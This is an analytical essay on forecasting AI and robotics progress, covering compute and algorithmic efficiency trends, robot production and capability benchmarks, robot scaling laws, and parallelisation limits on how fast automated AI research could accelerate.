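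*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a 77 per cent increase in spending buys about 2.3 times as much computing power, not five times. Training runs can grow faster than spending for a while by taking a larger share of the available chips, but that share cannot rise forever. Spending growth is also limited. At 77 per cent a year, the four companies would spend about $4 trillion in 2029.

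Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficiency grows about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's central estimate is about sixfold, but its range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Other estimates are as high as 16- to 60-fold.

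Much of the disagreement arises because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Epoch AI first estimates how much capability rises with computing power, then attributes the remaining improvement to algorithms. If computing power contributes little, the remainder is large, and it would take far more computing power to match it without better algorithms. Small differences in the first estimate therefore have a large effect on the result. The LLaMA 2 family implies an efficiency gain of fourfold a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. Epoch AI is suspicious of the second figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

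The estimates also measure different things. The highest tend to measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an existing model, which is easier than improving on the best one. The price of using a model, as opposed to training one, can fall even faster. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold drop between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year, in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on one benchmark.

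Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many measured efficiency gains result from larger training runs. Some innovations save little computing power in small models but much more in large ones, so their measured value rises as models grow, even if researchers discover nothing new. If this is right, slower growth in computing power would also slow algorithmic progress.

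### Shrinking gains on a nearly solved test

A weaker argument for diminishing returns comes from *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which compares yearly spending on AI research and development with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

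But the gains had to shrink, because the best models were already close to the maximum score. Suppose a 16-point gain in one year raised the record from 44 to 60 per cent, and a later 3.6-point gain raised it from 88 to 91.6 per cent. Each gain would cut the share of wrong answers by roughly 30 per cent, the first from 56 to 40 per cent and the second from 12 to 8.4 per cent. Over the period of El Louadi's comparison, METR's time horizon also grew at least exponentially, and the rise in Epoch AI's index accelerated.

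The spending figures aren't a good measure of effort on this test either. They combine data from several investment trackers and include spending on much more than improving test scores. El Louadi also observes that AI progress up to 2025 had relied on rapidly growing resources. That claim is better supported, because the evidence from scaling laws doesn't depend on MMLU.

### What happens if growth in computing power slows?

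Suppose growth in computing power falls to a third of its present rate. For an exponential, this means a third as many doublings a year, so growth of 4.5-fold a year becomes about 1.65-fold. The effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. The table uses Epoch AI's split, in which algorithms account for 54 per cent of the improvement, and assumes that the time horizon keeps its relation to the index:

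| | Index points a year | Time to gain 35 points | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 14 | 2.5 years | 4 months |
| Only computing power slows | 9.7 | 3.6 years | 5.8 months |
| Computing power and algorithms both slow | 4.7 | 7.5 years | 12 months |

In both slowdowns, the index keeps rising along a shallower straight line, and the time horizon keeps growing exponentially with a longer doubling time. For the line to curve, computing power would have to stop growing exponentially. If developers added the same amount of computing power each year, for example, the first doubling might take one year, the second two and the third four, so the yearly gain in the index would keep shrinking.

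Nesov's forecast resembles the last row of the table. He expects the rapid growth in funding to end between 2029 and 2032. After that, computing power would grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, and progress would be about a third as fast, so an improvement like that of the previous two and a half years would take about eight. The slowdown could be worse than he expects. If spending stopped growing and chips improved 1.3-fold a year, computing power would grow at about a sixth of the recent fivefold rate. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion, the index would gain about 2.3 points a year.

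Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress slows when growth in computing power slows. In their model, computing power for experiments limits algorithmic research, so halving the growth rate of that computing power eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The time horizon's growth rate therefore halves too. They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which the algorithms stay the same while the computing power varies. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power, as the model requires. However, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores.

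They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A 50 per cent time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent horizon of one month would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer at the higher success rate because more of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown.

The 2029 date came from the older seven-month doubling time, which now looks too long. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from the 16-hour time horizon that Claude Mythos Preview had reached by spring 2026. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown, so the slowdown would instead delay progress to longer tasks.

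Ord expects the slowdown sooner. In the discussion thread, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase the computing power for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for initial training, and then about tenfold again. Beyond that, further gains would require larger increases in total computing power. Epoch AI's index still showed no slowdown in November 2026, which is consistent with his forecast but only weak evidence for it.

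All three forecasts assume that growth in computing power continues to drive progress. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research enough to offset slower hardware growth.

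## Are robots improving at the same pace?

Language models learn mostly from text people had already written, and a developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movements to learn from, and a factory has to build each robot. So although the newest robots run on similar neural networks, the growth rates of the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index may not apply to them.

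### Robot numbers

The fastest growth in robotics is in production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots of five types manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022:

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
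| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average of the five doubling times is about three years. The six-month figure for humanoids is the least reliable, because growing from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million.

Humanoid production also can't keep doubling this fast for long without more parts. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast but weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. If humanoid makers bought all of the world's current output of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. At the present rate, production would reach that limit after five doublings, or two and a half years. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030,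 which would raise the limit.

None of these figures measures skill. A factory can double its output without making its robots more capable. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Sales of quadrupeds grew while Chinese manufacturers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent. Most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing because the machines can do little useful work. Some of the most capable robots are robotic arms, the type with the slowest growth.

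### What robots could do in early 2026

To judge ability directly, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, and they counted only robots that worked without human control. They asked how often the robot succeeded, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost and whether its skill transferred to new objects and places. They then gave each task one of five ratings:

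| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
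| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in a few real places | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and at a profit to the user | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

Navigation is further ahead than manipulation, the handling of objects, because it tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking is the exception among manipulation tasks, since the owner can design the surroundings around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

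Most of the robots were three to ten times slower than people, but this matters less because robots can work longer hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly as much as a person does in seven hours. In homes, cost matters more than speed. Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90 per cent reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. Figure's humanoid, which the company has shown folding towels, costs $130,000.

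The main obstacle was transferring skills to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations used a robot trained on one task in one setting, and few developers tested it on anything else. One exception was the start-up Physical Intelligence, whose robots folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home and tidied bedrooms they had not seen in training. DYNA Robotics' robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months in commercial laundries, but this was a weaker test of transfer because towels vary little.

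A single success rate for "household tasks" hides these differences. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail at roughly 88 per cent of such tasks. Physical Intelligence reports 95 per cent success at folding T-shirts and shorts. Both figures can be right, because the result depends on the tasks chosen and how much practice the robot has had.

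The Epoch AI assessment also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't give a growth rate. Repeating it every year would show which tasks had moved up, but not whether progress was speeding up, because the five ratings have an order but no measured distance between them.

### From somersaults to sandwiches

Robots' athletic abilities have improved very quickly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, which is faster than any human. But the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) explains that running and dancing reveal little about how well a robot can do useful work, because the floor stays the same whatever the robot does, while a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when picked up.

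In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 manipulation challenges, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. They included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, far sooner than Holson expected. However, its robot succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. The company had also trained the robot separately for each task. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, people guided it through 176 successful examples, which took about eight hours.

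Holson released a harder list of tasks in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, *Understanding AI* reported that there were no known announcements of a robot completing any of them. Robots had completed two-thirds of the earlier list within four months, so the apparent pace of progress depends on which list is used to judge it.

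Holson labelled two of the new tasks, taking out the trash and frying an egg, "long horizon", though neither takes longer than five minutes. Most robot models keep only a short record of what they have done, because their sensors produce up to a terabyte of data a day. Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep a record of up to 15 minutes by compressing its observations into text.

### How long is a robot's time horizon?

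METR's time horizon for software tasks had reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. Trends in other domains were also exponential, but METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Physical tasks are near the short end of that range.

The evidence on physical tasks is much thinner, and most of it comes from companies testing their own robots. Three results from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the lengths involved. Two are from Generalist, a start-up that trains models to control robot arms:

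| Preparation | Length of the tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, no further training (Generalist's GEN-1.5, August 2026) | 3 to 12 seconds | 59 per cent |
| About an hour of robot data for each task (Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026) | 12 to 16 seconds for two of them | 99 per cent |
| Typically several hours of data for each task (Physical Intelligence, December 2025) | A few minutes at most | 52 per cent |

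METR gives models tasks they have not practised, so the first row is the closest equivalent to its tests, although even there the robot gets a demonstration. That row suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps 12 seconds. Reaching 16 hours from there would take about 12 doublings. That would take six and a half years at the long-run rate METR measured for software, one doubling every 196 days, or about four years at one doubling every four months.

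Nobody knows whether robots follow either rate. The rows cover different robots, tasks and amounts of practice, so they can't form a trend. Within a few weeks of GEN-1.5's release, the start-up Skild AI announced that its model could learn tasks up to ten minutes long from a single video. Ten minutes is 50 times as long as 12 seconds, or more than five doublings. Such a large gap between announcements made so close together almost certainly reflects different tests more than different abilities.

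### Why small failure rates matter

Long physical tasks are hard partly because errors multiply from step to step, as they do for language models. A small gain in reliability on each step therefore makes a large difference to the whole task:

| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
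| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

The table assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure ruins the task. A robot that notices its mistakes and can retry may do much better. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, allowing one retry raises that to 99 per cent, because both attempts must now fail. A programming agent can nearly always retry, because it can restore the old version of a file. A robot can retry after dropping a sock, but not after dropping an egg. Rivière and Denain give unrecoverable timing errors as one reason cooking is so hard.

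The shape of progress also depends on how reliability is measured. Suppose a robot's failure rate per step falls tenfold every two years, so that its success rate goes from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9. The success rate seems to level off, while the number of steps the robot can complete before failing grows exponentially. Customers may instead see a sudden change. A warehouse that needs 99 per cent reliability has no use for the robot at first, but two years later the robot is worth buying.

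Self-driving cars show how long the last improvements can take. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A decade later, Waymo had driverless taxis in 11 cities, and they crashed less often than human drivers there, but rare events still caused trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. But they sometimes sent requests for remote workers to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked the streets.

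### Can more data make robots better?

Robot developers now hope to repeat what worked for language models, which improved predictably as developers trained them on more data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reported one of the first scaling laws for robots:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next action in a recording, D is the amount of initial training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each type of task. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), so the error falls by the same percentage each time. The training data were 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 billion or more kept improving.

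Lower prediction error is useful only if robots do better at real tasks. In blind comparisons on real robots, Generalist found that models trained on more data succeeded more often. Its next model, GEN-1, learned from over half a million hours of data. According to Generalist, GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without the initial training. These figures match the averages for the three tasks for which the company gave separate results: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones.

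That cuts the failure rate from 36 per cent to 1 per cent in five months, but not all of the improvement came from more data. Generalist had also improved its algorithms, let the robots learn from experience and changed how the model runs on the robot. The company chose the tasks, and it says some others it tried did not reach 99 per cent success.

As with language models, the scaling law requires exponentially growing data for steady percentage improvement. Generalist was collecting about 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and the total it gave in April 2026 implies an average only slightly above that. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, doubling the original 270,000 hours takes 27 weeks, the next doubling takes 54 and the one after that takes 108. Under the formula, the error would then fall more and more slowly. Generalist says its collection is accelerating, but two totals are too few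 to show whether it has started to grow exponentially.

Collecting the data is also much slower than processing it. Generalist's computers can process about 60,000 hours (6.85 years) of recorded experience in a day. At that rate, they could process the original dataset, which took people 270,000 hours to record, in less than five days. But more people can record at the same time, and they don't need robots. Generalist uses cheap wearable devices, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) similarly relies on more than 100,000 hours of data from portable devices.

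Researchers disagree about how serious the shortage of robot data is. Generalist declared in 2025 that data no longer limited robotics. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) still calls scaling laws in robotics largely an open question because good data on physical interaction are scarce. In its experiments, world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, made better predictions when they were larger and had more training data. The improvement carried over to planning a robot's movements.

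Some of the shortage may come from incompatible formats. Robots have different arms, joints and cameras, so the same movement can be recorded as quite different numbers in two datasets. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 38,100 hours of openly available robot data and videos filmed from a person's viewpoint. Adding more data helped only after the developers converted everything to a shared description of movement.

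More varied data won't necessarily make a robot more precise either. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, the ability to handle new objects and places, from depth, the precision of a physical skill. A robot can learn what a key is from the web and where keys go from videos, and still miss the keyhole. Rivière and Denain found the same gap. Tidying had started to transfer to new homes, but key insertion had not transferred to new locks.

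Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, provides the most striking evidence for breadth. The model had trained for over eight months and could attempt a new task after a single demonstration. With five minutes of data and ten small updates, its average success on ten simple tasks rose from 59 to 83 per cent. Earlier models often needed tens of thousands of updates. If outside tests confirm this, it weakens the main reason for expecting slow progress, because a robot that learns a task in minutes doesn't need a separate training project for each one. But 83 per cent on short tasks is still far below what a warehouse requires.

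### Testing takes real time

A developer can test a language model on thousands of questions at once, but a robot test takes as long as the task, and then someone has to put the objects back. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists these resets among the burdens that tests of language models do not have.

Developers also need more tests as robots become more reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes five minutes including the reset, one robot would need 250 hours. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which by the same reasoning indicates a reliability of at least 99.8 per cent, provided the run was typical. For its 86 consecutive T-shirts, the minimum is only about 97 per cent.

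A hundred robots could complete the 3,000 trials in two and a half hours, but the developer would have to buy and maintain them. Simulation is a cheaper way to work in parallel, because a computer can run many virtual robots at once and reset them instantly. When the Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with models trained for single tasks, it ran 47,000 trials in simulation and 1,800 on real robots. The broadly trained model matched or outperformed the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

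However, a simulation contains only the physics its programmers put in, and contact between objects is especially hard to reproduce. This is another reason why navigation is ahead of manipulation, since navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. GEN-1.5 may offer a way around the problem. A real robot using the model was able to copy a task from a simulated demonstration, although the model's initial training had included no simulated data.

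Some faults appear only with wear. After working normally for thousands of steps, robots made by Agility Robotics started to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed until a cable came loose. More robots would have produced more examples of the fault, but each robot would still have had to walk far enough for it to develop.

### Brooks's case for slow progress

Rodney Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that people often assume one kind of progress must move as fast as another. He distinguishes the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy. Brooks has worked in AI for 50 years and founded companies that sold humanoid robots to factories and put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In his experience, a technique rarely gets into a working robot within ten years of its first laboratory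 demonstration.

Brooks accepts that technologies can grow exponentially but thinks such growth can be too slow to matter. One of his examples is using quantum computers to break encryption by finding the prime factors of large numbers. The largest number a quantum computer had factored grew from 4 binary digits in 2001 to 35 in 2024, or 31 doublings. Brooks estimates that reaching the 1,024 digits of the weakest common encryption could take another 500 years at that rate, though by his own figures it would take more than 700.

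He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he thinks it may improve markedly. He believes companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism, because a machine that balances on two legs falls over if it loses power.

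Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year. By his own account they have held up well, and most of his errors came from being too optimistic. In mid-2026 he judged seven more of them ahead of their dates, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and declared the two about robots correct. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot in use would be able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, and that none would routinely carry packages from a van into a house. He had seen no convincing demonstrations of either, let alone products.

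This record deserves some weight, but it is less impressive than it looks. Brooks marks his own predictions, and in most of those about robots he predicts only that something will not happen before a certain year. Such a prediction is correct even if the technology arrives much later or never. The growth of the Falcon 9 rocket also surprised him, as its total number of launches rose by 38 per cent a year for eight years.

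A correct forecast doesn't refute exponential growth either. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026. If that number kept doubling each year, it would reach 20 in 2027 and 40 in 2028, and would pass 50 only in 2029, so his forecast would still be right.

His objection to the training data is easier to test. If models like GEN-1.5, which learn from recordings of people using simple grippers, master tasks that need more than two fingers, he will have been wrong about the data. Folding boxes and opening jars do not test this, because a two-fingered gripper can do both.

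### Could better language models speed robots up suddenly?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that scaling laws for robots may underestimate future progress. Robots already use small language and vision models to understand instructions and recognise objects. These models are good enough for those tasks, so a better chatbot doesn't usually produce a better robot. But once the most advanced general models pass some threshold of ability, they might control robots themselves or find much better ways to train them. Progress in robotics could then jump, even if present methods had been improving slowly.

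In early experiments, Anthropic tested general models as supervisors of a robot policy, a smaller model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Overall, the robot did slightly worse with supervision than with the policy alone, but the strongest models helped on tasks that the policy could not do by itself. Anthropic also found that general models performed far better with such a policy than when they controlled the arm directly, so performance still depended heavily on the specialised robot model.

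Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, expects a similar division of labour, with robotics companies building skills that take five to ten minutes to perform and general AI companies supplying the planning for longer tasks. *Understanding AI* doubts that planning and physical skills are so separate, because people often change their plans because of what they notice while working with their hands. If so, a model that plans software tasks well may still be bad at planning physical tasks such as kitchen work.

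Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, producing them in large numbers would take time. Denain and Rivière compared a scenario in which robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand with past emergencies such as the Second World War, when growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by between 1.4 and 2.2. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, and reducer makers would have to expand too.

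They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This estimate assumes ordinary human management and leaves out robots that help to build other robots. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who has said that humanoids will be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. The United States has about 130 million households, so that would take 13 million robots, more than the whole world could plausibly make in a year by then.

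## How much faster does research go when more researchers work at once?

Once AI systems can do research as well as human experts, adding researchers will mostly take computing power, whereas building millions of robots would take new factories and several years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies of such a system one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In tests of AI research lasting up to eight hours, models generated about 500,000 tokens per attempt. If one attempt counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

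The estimate assumes that expert-level models will cost about as much to run as today's models, and it leaves no chips for serving customers. Still, leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. If a company with 2,000 researchers gained the equivalent of 20 million, its research effort would grow 10,000-fold. Its research would almost certainly speed up by less than that, but estimates of the speedup differ enormously.

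### Why doubling the researchers need not double progress

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the people and equipment used for research may not double its output. A bakery with twice the ovens, flour and staff can make twice as much bread by doing everything twice. But anyone can reuse an idea once it exists, so a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

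Researchers who don't know each other's plans often choose the same idea. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random to test. With 100 researchers, the field tests about 63 different ideas. With 200, it tests about 87, only 37 per cent more.

A coordinator who assigned the ideas could prevent this duplication, but coordination takes time too. Ten people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950, so if everyone has to keep up with everyone else, communication grows much faster than the team. Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because of this extra communication. Managers and small teams reduce the number of conversations, but information then has to pass through more people.

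Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. If a project needs ten month-long rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the results of the one before, it takes ten months even with a thousand researchers. They may be able to reduce the number of rounds by running more experiments in each, but they can't run the rounds at the same time. The number of steps that must happen one after another is the project's serial depth.

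### The parallelisation exponent

Economists usually combine these effects in a single number, λ, the parallelisation exponent. Charles Jones included it in his 1995 model of economic growth. When it is below 1, economists speak of "stepping on toes", because researchers in a crowded field get in each other's way. Some analyses of runaway AI progress use the same model, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. The speed of research is

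speed = c × E^λ

where E is research effort and c depends on how advanced the technology already is. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed by 2^λ. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. At λ = 0.5, speed grows with the square root of effort, so 10,000 times the effort gives 100 times the speed.

| λ | Speed-up from twice the effort | Speed-up from 10,000 times the effort | Time to make a year's progress at the old pace |
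|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 100 | 3.7 days |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 53 minutes |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 400,000 | 79 seconds |

The last column is hard to believe for any of these values, even setting aside that it ignores the growing difficulty of discovery. A large training run can take three months or more, so nobody using today's methods could fit a year of AI progress into four days. The formula may describe modest increases in effort well but fail for a 10,000-fold increase.

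Researchers have used values of λ from across this range, most of them assumed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models international agreements to pause AI development, assumes 0.5, so quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 to project technological progress across the whole economy. The highest value, 1.4, is based on data. Chan and colleagues calculated it by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 central estimates for three subfields of AI research.

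A λ above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which could happen if a growing field lets people specialise and share tools. But Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who had published in each subfield. A narrow definition of the subfield misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed little. Either mistake distorts the estimate unless the number of authors counted grew at the same rate as the number of people who contributed. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same period, and may have caused some of the progress that seems to come from having more authors. Chan and colleagues warn that this would inflate estimates of the returns to research.

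Even perfect data on steady growth would not be enough to determine λ. In the model, growth is steady when rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of further improvements, which gives

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

where β, the difficulty exponent, is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Steady growth therefore reveals only the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines λ = 0.75 with β = 2.4 and assumes that research effort has grown by 4 per cent a year, so technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3.2, the result would be exactly the same. The two versions agree about the past but not about a sudden hundredfold increase in effort, which would make research 32 times faster in one and 100 times faster in the other. To tell them apart, economists need cases in which research effort changed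 abruptly.

The choice of λ has only a small effect on some forecasts. Tom Davidson of Forethought built a model of how soon AI could automate human work, with λ set at 0.7. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* lowered this to 0.1, at which 100 times the effort makes research only 1.6 times as fast. The forecast date became five years later, or two to three years later in a commenter's own runs of the model. The effect is probably small because the model relies heavily on growth in computing power before automation. A low λ would matter much more after automation, when the number of researchers could jump.

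### A hard limit on the speed-up

In the λ formula, research can reach any speed if there are enough researchers. Amdahl's law, from computer science, sets a limit instead. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the overhead of running a program on many processors seemed to be sequential, and that this alone would cap how much they could do, as *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) recounts. If a share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, then

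speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a project takes one worker ten days, and one of those days is serial work, so s is 0.1. With n workers, the other nine days shrink to 9/n days, but the serial day remains, so no number of workers can make the project more than ten times as fast.

| Workers | Speed-up if 10 per cent of the work is serial | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
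| 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 9.99 | 100 |

Up to about 80 workers, Amdahl's law gives a larger speed-up than the other formula, even though only Amdahl's law has a ceiling. An economist with data only on small teams could therefore conclude that extra workers help a great deal and miss the limit. Even a small serial share limits the speed-up. If 1 per cent of the work is serial, the maximum speed-up is 100, and even at 0.01 per cent, 10,000 workers are only 5,000 times as fast as one. Programmers call work with no serial part "embarrassingly parallel", but MetPX's *Amdahl's Law Applied* describes such cases as rare.

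Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work. In *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, Sun and Ni (1992) distinguish this from fixing the time and letting the amount of work grow. In the example, 100 workers can finish the ten-day project at most 9.2 times as fast. But if they use the full ten days for a larger project with the same one-day serial part, they can do 90 times as much work. In research, that could mean testing 90 times as many drugs in the same trial period. It would not help a chemist who must know how one drug performed before designing the next.

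A bottleneck can also slow research less than a strictly serial step would. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. For instance, slow laboratory experiments hold a field back less if better computer analysis can replace some of them. The strength of the bottlenecks may therefore differ a lot between fields such as cancer research and software design.

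### Trammell's ceiling on research effort

Trammell objects that the standard growth models apply λ without limit. In these models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are, so a field with enough researchers could make any advance in an arbitrarily short time. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern. Economists have tested these models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates that automated research might produce.

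Trammell illustrates his objection with a factory whose engineers are trying to make robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, introduce them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better tools, including better robots, might eventually let them rebuild the whole factory much faster. Until then, there is a limit to what extra engineers can achieve, even if no law of physics sets it.

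He uses "parallelisation technology" to mean the tools and methods that let people or machines divide research, coordinate it and recombine the results. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use.

Suppose a company's tools let at most 50,000 researchers work productively at once. If the company grows from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, its effective effort rises only 25-fold, because the other 19.95 million researchers add nothing. At λ = 0.5, its research then goes five times as fast instead of 100 times as fast. If better tools raised the limit to 200,000 researchers, research would go ten times as fast. Both limits are invented, because nobody has measured a real one.

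Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually improved fast enough that the main constraint was a shortage of researchers. If so, historical data would tell us little about where the ceiling is, just as data on small teams tell us little about Amdahl's limit. Automation could change the main constraint, because the number of AI researchers might grow much faster than the tools for using them improve. Raising the ceiling also takes research, which is subject to the same limits. Whether automated research would keep accelerating therefore depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises.

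*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual version, in which a growing AI workforce first takes on the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further increase in researchers has to work on tasks that are harder to divide. This is probably more realistic than a sudden ceiling, but the conclusion for very large workforces is similar.

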